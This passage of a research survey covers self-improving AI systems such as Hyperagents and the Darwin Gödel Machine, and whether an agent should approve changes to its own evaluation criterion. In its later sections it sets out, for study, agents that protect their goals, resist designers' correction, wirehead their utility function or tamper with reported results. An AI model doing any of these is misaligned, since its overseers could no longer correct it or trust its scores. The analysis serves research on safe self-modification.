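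An agent that sets its own rewards might give every state a high reward. Under U, it would gain nothing from this once it expected those rewards, because V and V̂ would then be equal. It could instead try to keep its expectations low by learning more slowly. Gershman replies that this would also reduce the rewards it actually gets, and he proposes a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, that gives those rewards some weight of their own. He says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm, so we don't yet know how well this defence works.

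Some machine-learning systems learn their own loss functions. Gershman does not count these functions as truly subjective, because the systems' designers tie them to an objective measure of performance. By that standard, EvoAbstract's measures of interestingness are not subjective either.

### J-Zero: a judge that trains alongside the tasks

Python cannot check whether an essay or advice is good, and a majority vote helps little when every answer is different, so a system that sets itself such tasks needs a judge. If the judge is fixed, the solver can improve only until the judge can no longer distinguish the solver's better answers from its worse ones. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore retrains the judge in every round, along with a Challenger and a Solver.

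The Judge gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The Challenger's reward is 1 minus the Solver's average score, minus a penalty for repetition. Unlike Absolute Zero, J-Zero does not set this reward to zero for impossible tasks. After training the Challenger, the system keeps only the tasks on which the Solver's scores vary most. J-Zero therefore has two fixed criteria for a worthwhile task, and they can rank tasks differently. For example, if the Solver's four answers to one task all score 0.1, and its answers to another score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the Challenger earns 0.9 for the first task and 0.5 for the second. But the filter ranks the second higher because the scores on the first don't vary.

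The Judge then learns from pairs of answers. If it ranked the pairs itself, training could reinforce its biases, so Chu and colleagues rank them by how the system produced them:

- The Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer.
- An answer pieced together from the Solver's solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above the answer the Solver gives in one go.

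For a task x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻))

where J is the Judge's raw score and σ converts the difference into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2, so training pushes the preferred answer's score up relative to the other.

The design treats the rankings as known in advance. To check them, Chu and colleagues had an outside language model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers. It chose the Solver's answer over the Challenger's in 87.9 per cent of cases in the first round, and this later fell to about 66 per cent. It chose the pieced-together answer in only 21.1 per cent of cases in the first round and in fewer than half until the fourth, though the share later rose to between 70 and 80 per cent. Each task supplies one pair of each kind, so only about 55 per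 cent of the first-round rankings matched the outside model's choices, ignoring ties, which is little better than chance.

The system improved all the same. The table shows the average scores of a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Version | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| With the Judge fixed | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| With the Judge retrained | 54.38 | 20.81 |

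With a fixed Judge, the system achieves about four-fifths of the full gain on checkable tasks and three-fifths on open-ended ones, so retraining the Judge helps most where no other check exists. The fixed-Judge version kept pace with the full system for about three rounds and then levelled off, while the full system improved through all ten. The pieced-together answers also became reliable from the fourth round, which fits the explanation that they trained the Judge to recognise answers better than the Solver's usual ones.

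The Judge revises its criterion, but the two ranking rules stay fixed, and the Judge began as an existing reward model. The rankings also depend partly on the Judge. If the Judge overrates long answers, the Solver learns to write longer ones. The first rule then ranks the Solver's answers above the Challenger's, which can confirm the Judge's mistake. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 partly checks for this, although another language model may also overrate long answers.

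### When the evaluation can change too

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a search in which evaluators evolve together with the agents they score. The search objective can change between epochs (stretches of the run) but not within one, which satisfies Koch's requirement that a measure stay fixed during a comparison. Coding agents that evolved alongside their evaluators beat the baseline on both coding benchmarks. The system also improved at writing papers and proofs, where a fixed benchmark cannot score the product directly. The search can add a curriculum, which changes the order or choice of tasks, or a term that rewards one part of the system for making another fail. Absolute Zero and R-Zero generate new tasks but have no comparable way to change what makes a task worthwhile.

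Zong and colleagues single out this system as a step beyond earlier ones, which revised the machinery of only one agent. They also list RLAnything, which rewrites its tasks, its rewards and the agent's policy together. When all of these change at once, a rising score is hard to interpret. The agent may have improved, the tasks may have become easier, or the evaluator may have become more lenient. Zong and colleagues recommend testing such systems on fixed benchmarks, which are also used to score many agents that rewrite their own code, and adding evaluators that took no part in the training. They also suggest pairing the current agents with earlier versions of their partners, which can show whether an agent has merely adapted to the partners it trained with.

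## Agents that rewrite the procedure by which they improve

An agent that invents its own tasks can still learn from them with a fixed procedure, such as a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Other systems rewrite this procedure, which Koch denotes as the mechanism M(t). The aim is for each improvement to make the next one easier to find.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of agents that rewrite their own improvement procedure to Schmidhuber's 1987 proposal to evolve learning procedures together with the solutions they produce. For a long time, such systems had to search through low-level code or the raw weights of neural networks. A modern system can write its procedure in English or Python, and a language model can propose edits to it, which greatly narrows the search for changes that work.

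### Prompts that rewrite prompts

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, evolve the instructions that a language model receives along with a question. A task-prompt P tells the model how to approach the question. A mutation-prompt M tells it how to rewrite a task-prompt, and can be as plain as "Make a variant of the prompt." To get a new task-prompt, the system joins the two and gives them to the model:

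P′ = LLM(M + P)

It rewrites the mutation-prompt in the same way, with the help of a third instruction, H:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

Each unit contains a mutation-prompt and the task-prompts it rewrites, usually two that the model applies in sequence. The system picks two units at random and compares how well their task-prompts perform on batches of 100 training questions. It then overwrites the lower-scoring unit with a mutated copy of the other, using one of nine kinds of mutation. In one kind, the system sets aside the current prompts and has the model list 100 hints about the original problem, so that the search can return to the task if its prompts have drifted away from it.

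A mutation-prompt has no score of its own. It survives if the task-prompts in its unit lead to good answers, so a poor mutation-prompt can persist for a while when it is paired with a good task-prompt.

With a prompt found by Promptbreeder, the model PaLM 2-L correctly answered 83.9 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". The best prompt from OPRO, which uses a single mutation-prompt throughout, reached 80.2 per cent. The two methods also score prompts differently, so this gap does not measure how much rewriting mutation-prompts contributed.

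Neither formula changes H. A system that rewrote H in the same way would need another instruction to do so, which is a very simple form of the mechanism regress.

### A network that changes its own weights

In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) try to do without the top level, the fixed procedure that improves the learning algorithm. In an ordinary neural network, a fixed algorithm such as backpropagation changes the weights. In a self-referential network, the network's own outputs change them, including the weights that will produce the next change. A layer with N activations can have N² weights, so the network must use each activation to calculate many weights. One way is to multiply every number in one list by every number in another, so two lists of three numbers give nine products.

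A network that changes itself at random won't usually get better. Kirsch and Schmidhuber therefore add a procedure they call fitness monotonic execution:

1. Store one or more networks with random weights.
2. Pick a stored network, favouring those with a higher average reward.
3. Run it for a set number of steps, during which it acts and changes its own weights.
4. Store the resulting network as well, and go back to step 2.

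Kirsch and Schmidhuber first tested their procedure on a self-modifying network that chose between two levers, one of which always gave a reward of 1 and the other 0. After about 40 rounds the network always chose the rewarded lever, but hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did equally well. When the levers swapped at random intervals, the network learned to switch, provided it received the reward as an input. On the harder task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, it improved faster than hill climbing. The researchers take this to suggest that the procedure selects good ways of self-modifying as well as good behaviour, but they describe their evaluation as minimal.

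They also show that self-reference does not extend what a network can compute. An ordinary network with a large enough memory can store the weights of a self-referential one and imitate it step by step. But the ordinary network cannot change some of its own weights, so an outside algorithm normally has to choose them.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their procedure is itself a minimal meta-optimiser, meaning one more fixed improver at the top. They say that optimisers usually determine how a solution changes, while here the networks generate every change themselves. That is a good reason to say that the chain of improvers has ended, but the procedure still favours networks with a high reward, and the networks cannot alter that criterion.

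### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is beneficial. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with tests on coding benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues' system begins with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the Python code around it. The code gives the model one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The system selects a parent agent from an archive. The parent reads the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The researchers keep lower-scoring agents because a later improvement may build on them.

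After 80 iterations, the score had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, which consists of problems in Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had gained better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs and a form of peer review, while the language model stayed the same.

The design assumes that an agent with a higher benchmark score is also better at modifying itself. This is plausible for coding, because self-modification is a coding task, but less plausible elsewhere, since learning to write better poetry does not in itself make an agent better at editing its own code. The agents also cannot edit the researcher-written prompt used to turn each agent's logs into an instruction for the next change.

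### Hyperagents: one program for both jobs

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove that limit. It calls the part of a system that modifies other parts a meta agent, and argues that a fixed meta agent can make only the improvements its design allows. Adding a second meta agent to improve the first would not solve the problem, because the second would also be fixed, and adding more "ultimately leads to an infinite regress of meta-levels".

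An alternative is the hyperagent, a single program that contains both the task agent, which solves the problems, and the meta agent. The meta agent can edit any of the program's code, including its own.

The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the answer. Its meta agent receives the locations of the code and of earlier results, along with the number of iterations left. Its instruction is to modify any part of the code, with no definition of an improvement. The search then repeats four steps:

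1. It selects parents from the archive.
2. Each parent's meta agent edits a copy of the whole hyperagent.
3. The evaluator, which the hyperagents cannot edit, scores the new version.
4. If the new version runs, it joins the archive with its score.

Suppose a meta agent adds a memory file to its own code. The change doesn't affect how that version was made, but if the search later selects that version as a parent, the agent will use the memory file when it edits the next copy.

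### The selection formula

The search gives agent i a weight that depends on its score αᵢ and on nᵢ, the number of working versions already made from it:

sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (αᵢ − α_mid)))

wᵢ = sᵢ × 1/(1 + nᵢ)

Here α_mid is the average score of the three best agents. The first formula is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that gives 0.5 to an agent at that average, more to agents above it, and very little to agents far below it. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

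In an invented archive, the initial agent D led to A, and A led to B and C. The three best scores average 0.6.

| Agent | Score | Versions made from it | Sigmoid | Weight | Chance of selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.7 | 2 | 0.731 | 0.244 | 24.0% |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 49.2% |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 26.5% |
| D | 0.1 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.3% |

A has the highest score, but the search is more likely to continue from B or C, because it has already tried A twice.

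This formula is the system's interestingness criterion, since it determines which products are worth pursuing. Zhang and colleagues call the factor 1/(1 + nᵢ) a novelty bonus, but it doesn't compare agents with one another as novelty search does. An agent that works in an entirely new way gets the same weight as one that differs from its parent by a single word if the two have equal scores and equally many offspring.

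### Results in paper review and robotics

The main experiment had two kinds of task. In paper review, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In robot reward design, it wrote a reward function to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that would get the robot's body as high as possible.

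Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times for 100 iterations. The table gives median test scores, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, first meta agent throughout | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
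| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the gain in judgement. The initial agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, so some of the early improvement came from learning the format. One later version accepted 99 per cent of the papers and judged 49 per cent of them correctly. This suggests that the conferences had accepted about half, so random guessing would score around 0.5. A more useful comparison is the 0.630 scored by an AI reviewer from earlier work.

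The versions without an editable meta agent or an archive did much worse, and Zhang and colleagues report these differences as significant at the 5 per cent level. With five pairs of runs, however, the exact form of their test can reach that level only if it is one-sided and all five pairs favour the same method. The fixed meta agent was also a weak baseline, because it kept its bare initial instruction for the whole run. The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose instructions people had adapted to the new tasks, is a stronger baseline. Hyperagents did about as well without that work, and their lead over it was not significant.

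In robotics, the obvious reward is the robot's height. A robot trained on it learns to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. Jumping takes the body higher, but the robot has to crouch first, so the obvious objective is deceptive, like the one in Lehman and Stanley's maze. The hyperagents' reward functions nearly always produced jumping.

On Polyglot, the hyperagents' score rose from 0.084 to 0.267 (0.231–0.280), while the Darwin Gödel Machine's rose from 0.142 to 0.307, so the more general design brought no advantage in coding. Zhang and colleagues measure progress in iterations rather than computing time. An evolved agent may call the language model more often than its ancestors, so extra computing may explain some of the improvement.

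### What the meta agents added to themselves

The meta agents wrote tools for their own use. One tool recorded the score of every version and calculated whether recent ones were doing better. Another stored notes for later versions to read.

In one run, the notes compared three versions of the paper reviewer. Version 55 was right 63 per cent of the time but too harsh, accepting only 25 per cent of papers. Version 64, which the notes described as the best balanced, was right 61 per cent of the time. Version 66 accepted 94 per cent of papers and was right only 52 per cent of the time. The notes attributed its leniency to phrases such as "critical yet fair", and the next version included explicit grounds for rejection.

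Here the program had written a small criterion of its own, balance, without being told to, and by that criterion it ranked version 64 above a version with a higher score. The evaluator still counted only correct predictions, so favoring balance could help a lineage survive only if it led to more correct predictions. EvoAbstract's measures of interestingness similarly depended on the fixed list of mathematics.

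### Transfer to mathematics grading

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta agents had learned something general by moving them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They chose hyperagents from the paper-review and robotics runs whose descendants had improved most, giving less weight to improvements that came many generations later. Each transferred meta agent then had 50 iterations to produce better graders and could not change itself. They scored each meta agent by subtracting the starting grader's test score from that of its best grader, which they chose using separate validation problems.

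The researchers also transferred each half of the hyperagent alone, replacing the other half with the original version.

| What they transferred | Median improvement | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The meta agent accounts for nearly all of the gain. Starting from the original task agent, all five transferred meta agents improved the grader by at least 0.55, while the original meta agent improved it by at most 0.13. With a transferred task agent, the original meta agent reached 0.56 in one run but stayed below 0.2 in the other four. These results are the clearest evidence in the work that the improvement procedure itself got better.

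The starting grader again scored zero because of its answer format, so part of the 0.620 comes from fixing the format. The original meta agent mostly failed to do even this, and the transferred ones may have succeeded partly because they habitually check results and fix obvious faults. That habit would be useful in many fields, but it is a more modest skill than designing a good grader.

The evidence that such gains accumulate is weaker. When the meta agents could keep changing themselves for 200 iterations, runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720) and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680). The difference was not significant. In another run, the system started from an expert-designed grader and raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601.

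### The editable boundary

A hyperagent can edit its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow, and can change the number and order of its calls to the language model. It cannot edit other parts of the system.

| Component | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Hyperagents, selection test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools and workflow | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that plans the next change | Fixed | Editable | Editable |
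| Parent selection | Fixed | Fixed | Editable |
| Evaluator and task data | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Language model and number of iterations | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

Zhang and colleagues say they keep these parts fixed for safety, to prevent cheating on the evaluation, and to make runs comparable. They also concede that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary", such as its hardware, execution environment or objective.

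Of the parts that stay fixed, only the objective ranks one program above another, so it determines which changes count as improvements. Fixed hardware, like Hofstadter's interpreter, leaves the program free to change in any direction.

Self-reference resolves the mechanism regress because the hyperagent needs no second meta agent to improve the first. The transfer experiment suggests that a meta agent can improve itself by editing itself. The criterion regress remains because the program can rewrite any part of how it proposes changes, but not how the evaluator scores the results.

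### When agents rewrite the selection rule

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite one otherwise fixed criterion, the rule for selecting parents. The initial rule chose parents at random. The newest agent in the archive always chose the next parents, using its own version of the rule. A new rule therefore took effect as soon as its agent joined the archive, even if that agent scored badly and nobody had compared the new rule with the old one.

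In all five runs, the agents replaced random choice within a few iterations. They wrote variants of a well-known formula that adds a bonus for neglected options:

score + c × √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of versions made from the agent, N is the total for all agents, and c sets the size of the bonus. Later rules also rewarded diversity or increased c when progress stalled.

| Parent selection | Average test score on both tasks | 95% interval |
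| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Rewritten by the agents | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Designed by the researchers | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

The order is what one might expect, but none of the differences is significant and the intervals overlap widely. The results are compatible with either a useful improvement over random choice or no improvement.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the agents' rules were too complicated and too sensitive to their settings. In the invented archive, even the basic formula is sensitive to c. With unadjusted scores, B ranks first when c = 1 (1.78 to A's 1.38), but A ranks first when c = 0.1 (0.77 to B's 0.72).

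The agents had revised the criterion for choosing which of them the search builds on, which goes further than editing their own tools. But their rules still took the fixed evaluator's scores as input, and Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of score to judge whether the rewritten rules helped.

### Moving the boundary further

A successor, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, September 2026), leaves the boundary in much the same place. It applies the method to optimisers in which a neural network steers a search for the lowest value of an unknown function. A task agent edits the optimiser's code, and a hyper agent edits the task agent's prompts and its own. Each new optimiser's score is the fraction of the distance from the search's starting value to the best possible value that it covers. If a search starts at 100, the best value is 0 and the optimiser reaches 20,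 the score is 0.8.

Yu and colleagues report that the evolved optimisers outperform existing ones on three classes of problem. The system evaluates each version in the same way as the first and chooses parents by their score and number of offspring, as the two earlier systems do. But the evaluation procedure is part of the project's code, which the agents have wide permission to edit. Scores from different versions are comparable only if the agents leave that procedure unchanged or are prevented from changing it.

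Zhang and colleagues write that a fully self-referential algorithm should, in principle, be able to modify every part of itself, including how it selects and evaluates agents. They propose letting the tasks evolve with the agents, then letting the agents modify the search loop and the evaluation, and eventually the execution environment and the hardware. Their main practical reason is that improvement levels off within a few hundred iterations, perhaps because the tasks and the evaluation never change. The unchanging language model could also be the cause, and their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

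An editable evaluation would also be harder to study than editable parent selection. Zhang and colleagues could compare their own selection rules with the agents' because the same evaluator scored both. If agents could also rewrite the evaluator, a rising score would be as hard to interpret as it is in RLAnything, and the comparison would need a test that the agents could not edit.

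## Whether the old, the new or an outside criterion approves the change

A system that can edit its own evaluator needs an approval rule for deciding whether a revised criterion replaces the current one. The rule can use the current criterion, the proposed one, or an outer evaluator, which is a measure the system cannot edit. These three options can lead to opposite decisions on the same proposal.

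### Two proposals under three rules

Suppose a system rates artefacts from 0 to 1 for novelty and for usefulness. Artefact A has a novelty of 0.9 and a usefulness of 0.1, while artefact B has 0.4 and 0.8. The current criterion averages the two ratings, so B wins by 0.6 to 0.5. Under proposal 1, only novelty would count, so the system would pick A. Under proposal 2, every artefact would score 1, so the system would pick at random. As an outside measure, someone counts the later discoveries that build on each artefact and finds 3 for A and 2 for B.

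| What judges the change | Keep the current criterion | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each criterion scores its own pick | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | Both proposals pass |
| The current criterion scores every pick | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | Both proposals fail |
| The outside count | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Proposal 1 wins |

(The last two figures for Proposal 2 are averages over A and B.)

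When each criterion scores its own pick, the rule rewards generous scoring, and the emptiest proposal does best. A fairer version uses the proposed criterion to score both picks. Proposal 1 still passes, by 0.9 to 0.4, but Proposal 2 only ties, at 1 each. Even so, no proposal can lose this test, because each criterion's pick is the artefact it rates highest. Likewise, no proposal can win if the current criterion scores both picks, because it already rates B highest.

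### Why an agent might protect its goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is to protect the utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent values it. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. If someone tried to make it value checkers too, the robot would resist, because the change would make it play less chess. The Church Times quotes his more drastic example, in which an arsonist changes a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books, and the agent would then destroy the books it now wants to preserve.

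Omohundro allows for exceptions: a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals and promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Both systems would still judge the change by their current goals. In the example with A and B, a sponsor might offer enough computing time to make two artefacts like A if the system adopts Proposal 1. If the system adds up the scores of its artefacts, the offer scores 1.0 under the current criterion, compared with 0.6 for B alone, so the system approves the change.

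*AI prediction case study 5* objects that humans don't fit the argument, because they do not maximise expected utility and many do not try to become more rational. This counts against a claim about all minds, but much less against a claim about agents that do maximise expected utility. Few of the open-ended systems described so far do this. DeLeNoX, for example, replaces its encoder on schedule without predicting what the next one will favour, so it cannot act to preserve the old one.

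### Three ways to value a changed future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and γ is again the discount factor.

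Let hₖ be everything that has happened in the world up to step k. The agent starts with the utility function u₁, then has u₂, and so on. What Everitt and colleagues call a hedonistic agent scores each step by the function it will have afterwards. It maximises the expected value of

u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

The other two kinds of agent score every step by the current function:

u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

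When predicting the future, an ignorant agent assumes that it will keep choosing actions as it does now, however it modifies itself. A realistic agent takes into account that a different utility function would lead it to act differently.

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each:

- A hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt a function that gives 1 to everything. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² and so on, which equals 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value. With γ = 0.9, that is 10.
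- An ignorant agent is indifferent. In the example, it expects to pick B and score 0.6 whichever criterion it adopts, so it may damage itself by accident.
- If a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, all its later versions also choose actions that are optimal by u₁.

The proof for the realistic agent is by contradiction. Suppose the agent switched to a way of choosing actions that scored lower under u₁ in some situation that might arise. It could have taken the same action in the world without switching, and the expected total of u₁ would have been higher. So the switch was not optimal, which contradicts the assumption that the agent chooses optimally.

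Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent exploits the bug. A realistic agent does not, because its future self would stop trying to win and would win fewer games. In the table, the hedonistic agent corresponds to letting each criterion score its own pick, and the realistic agent corresponds to letting the current criterion score every pick.

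### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent knows what every modification would do, and that the environment responds to what the agent does in the world and not to its choice of utility function. The second assumption excludes Omohundro's marketer, who pays for the change itself. The theorem also measures success by u₁. If u₁ is a poor guide to what the designers want, the agent will keep following it and resist their attempts to correct it.

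The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the function receives. A realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program so it reports wins that never happened, much as the heuristic H59 tampered with Eurisko's records.

The theorem does not rule out all self-modification either. For example, the agent can make its code faster if its behavior stays essentially the same. However, Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring, because methods that force an agent to explore typically lower its expected utility. This would be a serious fault in an open-ended system, which has to spend much of its time on things that do not yet score highly on its criterion.

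This result is consistent with the earlier example of a system that went from distance to novelty to turns and back, with every switch approved, because that system looked only one switch ahead. A realistic agent that started with distance would measure the whole run by distance, including the period when it rewarded turns. It would switch to novelty only if the distance gained outweighed any distance lost later. Approval by the current criterion therefore makes that criterion permanent only if the system also looks far enough ahead.

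### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine of Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, looks ahead by means of proof. Its initial program contains a problem solver, which acts in the world, and a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function u. This is typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a piece of new code together with a proof that

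u(run the new code now) > u(keep searching)

When the machine finds such a pair, it runs the new code, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher. The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, not calculate either one exactly. It may be easy to prove, for instance, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber therefore proves that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it now is better than waiting for another. The machine's proof that a rewrite is worth making must also account for its effect on all later rewrites. For this reason, Schmidhuber says the machine needs no separate levels for improving the improver, which is his answer to the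 mechanism regress.

The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one. In the example, both proposals would fail. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version, in which the machine need only prove that a change is no worse. Suppose a third proposal keeps the average of novelty and usefulness but breaks ties in favour of symmetrical artefacts. The machine would still pick B, so if it compared only these picks, it would reject the proposal under the strict version and accept it under the relaxed one. The relaxed version lets a system adopt new preferences, but only between options that its old criterion ranks equally.

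Approval by the old utility function can also end revision. Schmidhuber points out that in some dull environments a machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. In such an environment, a Gödel machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

*Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), a paper on interestingness and curiosity, proposes using a Gödel machine to pursue the paper's formal objective. A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove, however large. It would be hard to prove that a new interestingness criterion will lead to better discoveries, because that depends on what nobody has discovered yet.

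### The dilemma and its limits

In the example with A and B, the current criterion blocks real change, the proposed criterion approves itself, and an outside measure becomes the objective of the whole process. A designer who wants a system to really change its criterion therefore seems to have no good rule for approving the change, but none of these three claims holds in general without qualification.

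The current criterion could not prefer either proposal because A and B were the only artefacts available. In an open-ended search, the criterion also affects which artefacts the system finds. Suppose a search guided by Proposal 1 finds artefact C, with a novelty of 0.95 and a usefulness of 0.5. Proposal 1 picks C, and the current criterion scores C at 0.725, above B's 0.6. The current criterion therefore approves Proposal 1 as its replacement, as distance approved novelty in the earlier example.

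However, the current criterion has approved Proposal 1 only as a better guide for the search. If Proposal 1 also judged later proposals, usefulness would no longer count at all. A realistic agent would foresee this and could use novelty to guide the search but keep the average for judging the results, a division similar to the one in FERMAT.

A criterion can also fail its own test once it guides a search. Lehman and Stanley's robots walked further when bred for novelty than when bred for distance. A system that rewarded novelty would therefore reject a switch to distance if it judged the results by distance. This test can detect a criterion that defeats itself, but it can't detect a problem with Proposal 2, because Proposal 2 gives everything the same score.

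If the outside count of discoveries is used to rank the proposals, it becomes the system's objective. Hyperagents work similarly, with an evaluator they cannot edit ranking their versions. The system would still need its own criterion to choose between A and B, because the discoveries come too late to help, but that criterion would serve only to predict the count. Ranking by the count could also approve a criterion that makes no sense. Proposal 2, which picks at random, yields 2.5 discoveries on average, while the current criterion yields 2, so Proposal 2 would replace the current criterion if it were the only proposal.

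An outside measure can also serve only as a loose filter. If the rule requires at least 2 discoveries on average, the current criterion and both proposals qualify, so choosing among them requires some other method.

If people supply the outside judgement, a capable system might change the people instead of improving its products. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) addresses the related problem of an agent that corrupts the source of its rewards. It proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time. This makes explicit that someone has to choose whose judgement counts, and from what time.

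### Uncertainty about one's own criterion

One reply to the dilemma is that a system need not be certain of its current criterion. Suppose it assigns a 90 per cent probability to the average being the right criterion and 10 per cent to novelty alone. A's expected score is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54 and B's is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, so the system still picks B.

Suppose the system can find out which criterion is right before it picks. It would then choose B if the average is right and A if novelty is right, for an expected score of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.63. This is more than 0.58, so by its current standards the system has a reason to investigate and to change its criterion if the evidence points that way. In this case the old criterion approves a real change in advance.

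The reply is good, but it requires a fixed list of candidate criteria and a fixed rule for what counts as evidence. If the evidence is the number of later discoveries, the change still depends on the outside count. The candidates also need a common scale. If the novelty criterion gave scores from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, A would win by 1.35 to 0.94, even though the system still assigned that criterion only a 10 per cent probability of being right.

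The uncertainty also has to be part of the agent's permanent utility function. Everitt and colleagues note that if learning overwrites the initial utility function, a realistic agent has an incentive to turn itself into one that does not learn. The agent avoids this only if its permanent function already values the result of the learning, so that stopping would count as a loss. Its way of learning tastes then stays fixed, which leaves far more possibilities open than a fixed taste does.

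### A trial on a copy

A system that can copy itself could also install the new criterion in the copy, let it run, and judge the results. Koch describes this as one way for a criterion to change. The theorems of Everitt and colleagues assume that a system knows the effects of a modification in advance, but this system would not need to. The copy might also find artefact C, which the original never would.

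Even after a trial, the system needs a standard for judging the results. If the copy comes back with A, the original scores it 0.5 and rejects the change, while the copy scores it 0.9 and recommends the change. A longer trial would not settle this disagreement, because it is about the value of A rather than what happened.

Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber and his colleagues used a method that doesn't need the copy. The success-story algorithm lets a learner modify itself, including the way it modifies itself, and checks from time to time whether it has earned reward faster since each change. It undoes the changes that fail this test and builds on the rest. This requires no proofs, and Schmidhuber reports that such a learner solved a complex task in an environment it could only partly observe. He also concedes that the algorithm doesn't necessarily favour the best possible changes. The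 outside criterion is the rate of reward, so a learner could not use this method to replace reward with something else.

### Choices that change the chooser

Both replies assume that the system can put a value on the outcome of a change. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that people often cannot. Under standard decision theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. Someone deciding whether to have a first child on the basis of what it would be like has no values to put into this calculation.

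Paul compares this person to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows all the science of colour, but she cannot know what it is like to see red until she sees it. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative. Having a child can also be personally transformative, meaning it may replace a person's core preferences.

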